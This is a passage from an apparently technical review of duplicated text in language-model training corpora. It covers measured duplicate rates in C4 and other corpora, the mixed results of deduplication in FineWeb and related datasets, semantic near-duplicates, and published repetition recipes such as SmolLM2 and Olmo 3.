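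None of this work shows that repetition harms mid-sized models most. In the Markov-chain task, a larger network would be able to replace its general solution with memorized chains over a wider range of datasets, so the harm should keep increasing with size. But that task has no supply of fresh chains, which would continue to favor the general solution. Charton and Kempe's experiments include fresh examples, but their two arithmetic tasks used only one model size, so they cannot show whether the benefit of a repeated pool shrinks, or turns into harm, as models grow.

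## Duplicates in real training corpora and released models

In the controlled experiments, repetition did the most harm when a small pool of text appeared tens to thousands of times and its copies made up at least a tenth of the training data. Real corpora also contain text repeated that often, but it seems to make up only a few percent of the best-studied web corpus. Developers who repeat text on purpose usually choose much larger pools and train on them fewer than ten times. The harmful pattern therefore looks uncommon, although no one has measured which repeat counts harm the largest models.

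### How often text repeats by accident

Lee and colleagues searched four standard corpora for near-duplicates, which are whole documents that differ in only a few words. They also searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that appear word for word in more than one place.

| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
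| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 are small. About 1.8 million are pairs, while 280 contain more than 5,000 documents each, and the largest contains 250,933. About 3% of C4's 360 million documents have a near-duplicate. Pairs account for about a third of these, so groups of three or more make up only about 2% of the corpus. (This estimate is not in the paper.) When Hernandez and colleagues used repeated data for 3% of training tokens, the most harmful number of repetitions reduced effective model size by at most a factor of 1.15.

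The figures for passages are consistent with greater harm. Boilerplate can recur on thousands of pages that are otherwise different. If many of the repeated passages in RealNews have hundreds of copies, the share of text repeated a dangerous number of times could exceed the 10% used in the best-known experiments.

An uncleaned web crawl is far more repetitive. In the one behind *Olmo 3*, the average document appeared about three times.

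### What removing duplicates did for C4

Lee and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates and one without repeated passages. They trained each model for about two passes over its version. They also trained three 110-million-parameter models on each version.

The duplicates led to memorization. After one pass over the original corpus, 1.9% of the tokens that the large model generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from its training data. The figure was below 0.2% when the model was trained on either cleaned version.

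Harm to general prediction was harder to find. On C4 test documents with no near-duplicates in the corpus, all three versions gave similar results at both model sizes. This comparison is the closest to the controlled experiments, because the test text is new but comes from the same source as the training text. The results suggest that C4's duplicates did little damage.

Removing near-duplicates helped on Wikipedia and news text, but this may be because it changed the mix of training text. Many of C4's near-duplicates are computer-generated template pages, which are very different from encyclopedia articles. When the test set includes such pages, removing near-duplicates from the training data can increase loss. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 146-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens of C4, with and without further deduplication, and tested both on ordinary C4 text. The models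 trained on the further deduplicated text had higher loss.

Duplicates can also hide damage by leaking into the test set, where they can make a model that has memorized its corpus look better than it is. Lee and colleagues found that 14% of RealNews test articles had a near-duplicate in the training data. On LM1B, an existing model, Transformer-XL, had a loss of about 2.3 nats on test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 3.2 on the others.

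### When removing duplicates did not help

Common Crawl, the public archive behind most web corpora, captures many of the same pages repeatedly. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed copies across all 96 of its snapshots, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. They expected this to improve their models. They trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each version, and those trained on the deduplicated text scored little better on standard benchmarks. Removing copies only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores.

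The team traced the problem to the text left after deduplication. They had started with the newest snapshot and worked backward, deleting from each older one any page they had already kept. Only about a tenth of a 2013 snapshot remained. A model trained on that remainder did worse than one trained on the deleted pages, and the remainder had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Deduplicating across snapshots had shifted the mix toward pages that appear once and vanish, which are presumably worse on average than pages that stay online for years or that other sites copy.

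The comparison provides little evidence about harm from repetition, because most pages hardly repeated in these runs. A sample of 350 billion tokens is about 1% of 36 trillion, so a page with 100 copies would appear about once, and a page with 200,000 copies about 2,000 times. This fits the team's hypothesis that deduplication helps mainly by removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and can do harm when it removes groups of fewer than about 100.

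Pages would repeat more often in a much longer run. Dividing 20 trillion tokens by 4 trillion suggests that the average page appears in about five snapshots. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would process that page about five times, and a page captured in every snapshot nearly 100 times. Penedo and colleagues warn that small training runs cannot reveal the effect of such copies.

Other tests of web deduplication have given conflicting results. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found many duplicates left in its cleaned corpus, with no apparent harm to benchmark results. It suggests that only large numbers of duplicates matter, or that strict deduplication also discards good documents. *Primus* (2025) reports a clear benefit for cybersecurity pages taken from FineWeb. Deduplication shrank 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned more from the deduplicated tokens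 than from a random 0.23 billion tokens of the original. But if documents had about five copies each, the random sample held at most about two thirds as much distinct text as the deduplicated set. The model trained on the random sample may have done worse because it saw less varied text, not because the text was repeated.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset covering more than a thousand languages, uses the number of copies of a page as a clue to its quality. Its makers removed all duplicates within each language, then repeated some documents up to ten times. In most languages they checked, quality filters rejected unique pages and the most heavily copied pages more often than pages with a moderate number of copies. They therefore repeated these moderately copied pages most, which generally raised benchmark scores.

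### Texts with the same meaning

Deduplication software compares wording, but two differently worded texts may teach a model much the same thing. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues tested whether this depends on the model. They used each document's gradient, which determines how training on the document adjusts the model's parameters. They altered 1,000 web documents by swapping characters, deleting words, changing capitalization or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They then measured how closely each altered version's gradient matched the original's.

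In weaker models, a document's gradient could be at least as similar to the gradient of an unrelated English document as to that of its own translation. The translation's gradient was the closer match in more capable models. Larger models also began to show this sensitivity to meaning after fewer training steps.

The team's theory converts this similarity into a loss of variety. If n documents share one meaning and their gradients have similarity ρ, they are worth about

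n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent documents. Twenty versions of a text would be worth about seven documents if ρ were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5. (These values are illustrative.) The same corpus would then hold fewer distinct lessons for a larger model, as if its repeat count had risen.

Larger models also usually train on larger corpora, where close matches are more common. Kazdan and colleagues took about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a corpus from which most copies had already been removed. They used another model to represent each document's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbor. In samples of up to about a million documents, the typical distance shrank steadily as the sample grew. Beyond about 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, this faster decline began at roughly a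 tenth of that size.

A corpus cleaned of exact copies may therefore still be repetitive for a large model, but the study does not show that this repetition is harmful. The team could not afford to train models large enough to recognize shared meaning, so they used exact copies as a stand-in. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smaller models stayed on the normal trend even with small pools, while the larger ones fell increasingly behind it.

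However, training length grew with model size, so the largest model saw each document in a given pool about ten times as often as the smallest. That difference alone could explain much of the pattern. Exact copies are also duplicates for a model of any size, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of recognizing meaning.

Training texts that produce similar gradients might even be harmless. When a fact appears in twenty different wordings, the model has no single wording to memorize, and developers often add rephrased text deliberately. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training recipe that includes machine-rephrased web pages and repeats them for several epochs.

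### Repetition that developers choose

Published recipes mostly repeat good sources a few times. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, about two passes over their data. They tried to keep most sources to about four or five repeats. In their tests, one collection of mathematical web pages stopped helping after roughly ten passes, which they attribute to repetition. Another collection of similar size kept helping, so the content must also have mattered.

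Other teams repeat more of their text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. In *Olmo 3*, the average token of code appeared about three times. The team also ranked web pages by quality within each topic and repeated the best up to seven times, a limit they chose by experiment. One of their examples discards the worst 40% of pages and repeats the best 5% seven times.

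The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion. Strict quality filters and a hand-designed data mixture led to "excessive repetition in high-value subsets", so the developers switched to a broader selection of web pages.

The table compares two of these recipes with the small-pool experiments. The last two columns extend the formulas from those experiments to larger models, using the corrected exponents for 2022.

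| Model | Planned repeats | Heavy damage starts (2022 formula) | Worst repeat count (2026 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | about 5 for most sources | 28 | 32 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | up to 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | up to 7 | 5.5 | 2 |

SmolLM2 is well below the damaging range. The larger Olmo 3 model appears to be inside it, but this is weak evidence of harm. That model is about 90 times larger than the biggest one Chudnovsky and colleagues trained, and its repeated pools are also much larger relative to model size. The mathematical pages alone hold 34 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. The most harmful pool for the 344-million-parameter model had only about 0.01 tokens per parameter, which is far easier to memorize. The Olmo 3 team also chose its repeated pages for quality, not at random.

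Training data may contain accidental copies even when the recipe avoids planned repetition. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on 400 billion tokens from a mix of 450 billion and reports that the model saw no document twice. But two of the sources, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, come from Common Crawl, and the developers relied on each source's existing deduplication, so the same page could appear in both. A page could also appear several times in FineWeb-Edu, which inherits FineWeb's practice of removing copies only within each snapshot.

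### Why released models cannot settle the question

Measuring the harm from repetition in a released model would require a second model that differs only in how much of its training data is repeated. The closest available pairs also differ in other ways. Penedo and colleagues published test models trained with and without deduplication, but deduplication changed the mix of text as well as the number of copies. It also changed the mix between the two versions of Pythia, both of which were still trained on some repeated text. A fair comparison would replace each extra copy with a new document of the same kind, as the 2022 experiment in effect did.

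The deduplication experiments above could not have found a mid-size dip because detecting one requires at least three model sizes. Lee and colleagues trained two sizes, and Penedo and colleagues trained one. The Pythia models come in more sizes, so comparing the two versions at each size would be a more useful check, despite the differences in their data.

Even then, a dip might be hard to recognize. In the controlled runs, every document in the pool was repeated the same number of times, but a real corpus mixes pages that appear twice with passages that appear thousands of times. Each repeat count could do the most harm at a different model size, and the dips could blend into a small loss at every size. There is also no controlled result to compare larger models with, because the experiments on small repeated pools stop at about one billion parameters, which is smaller than every model in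 the table above.
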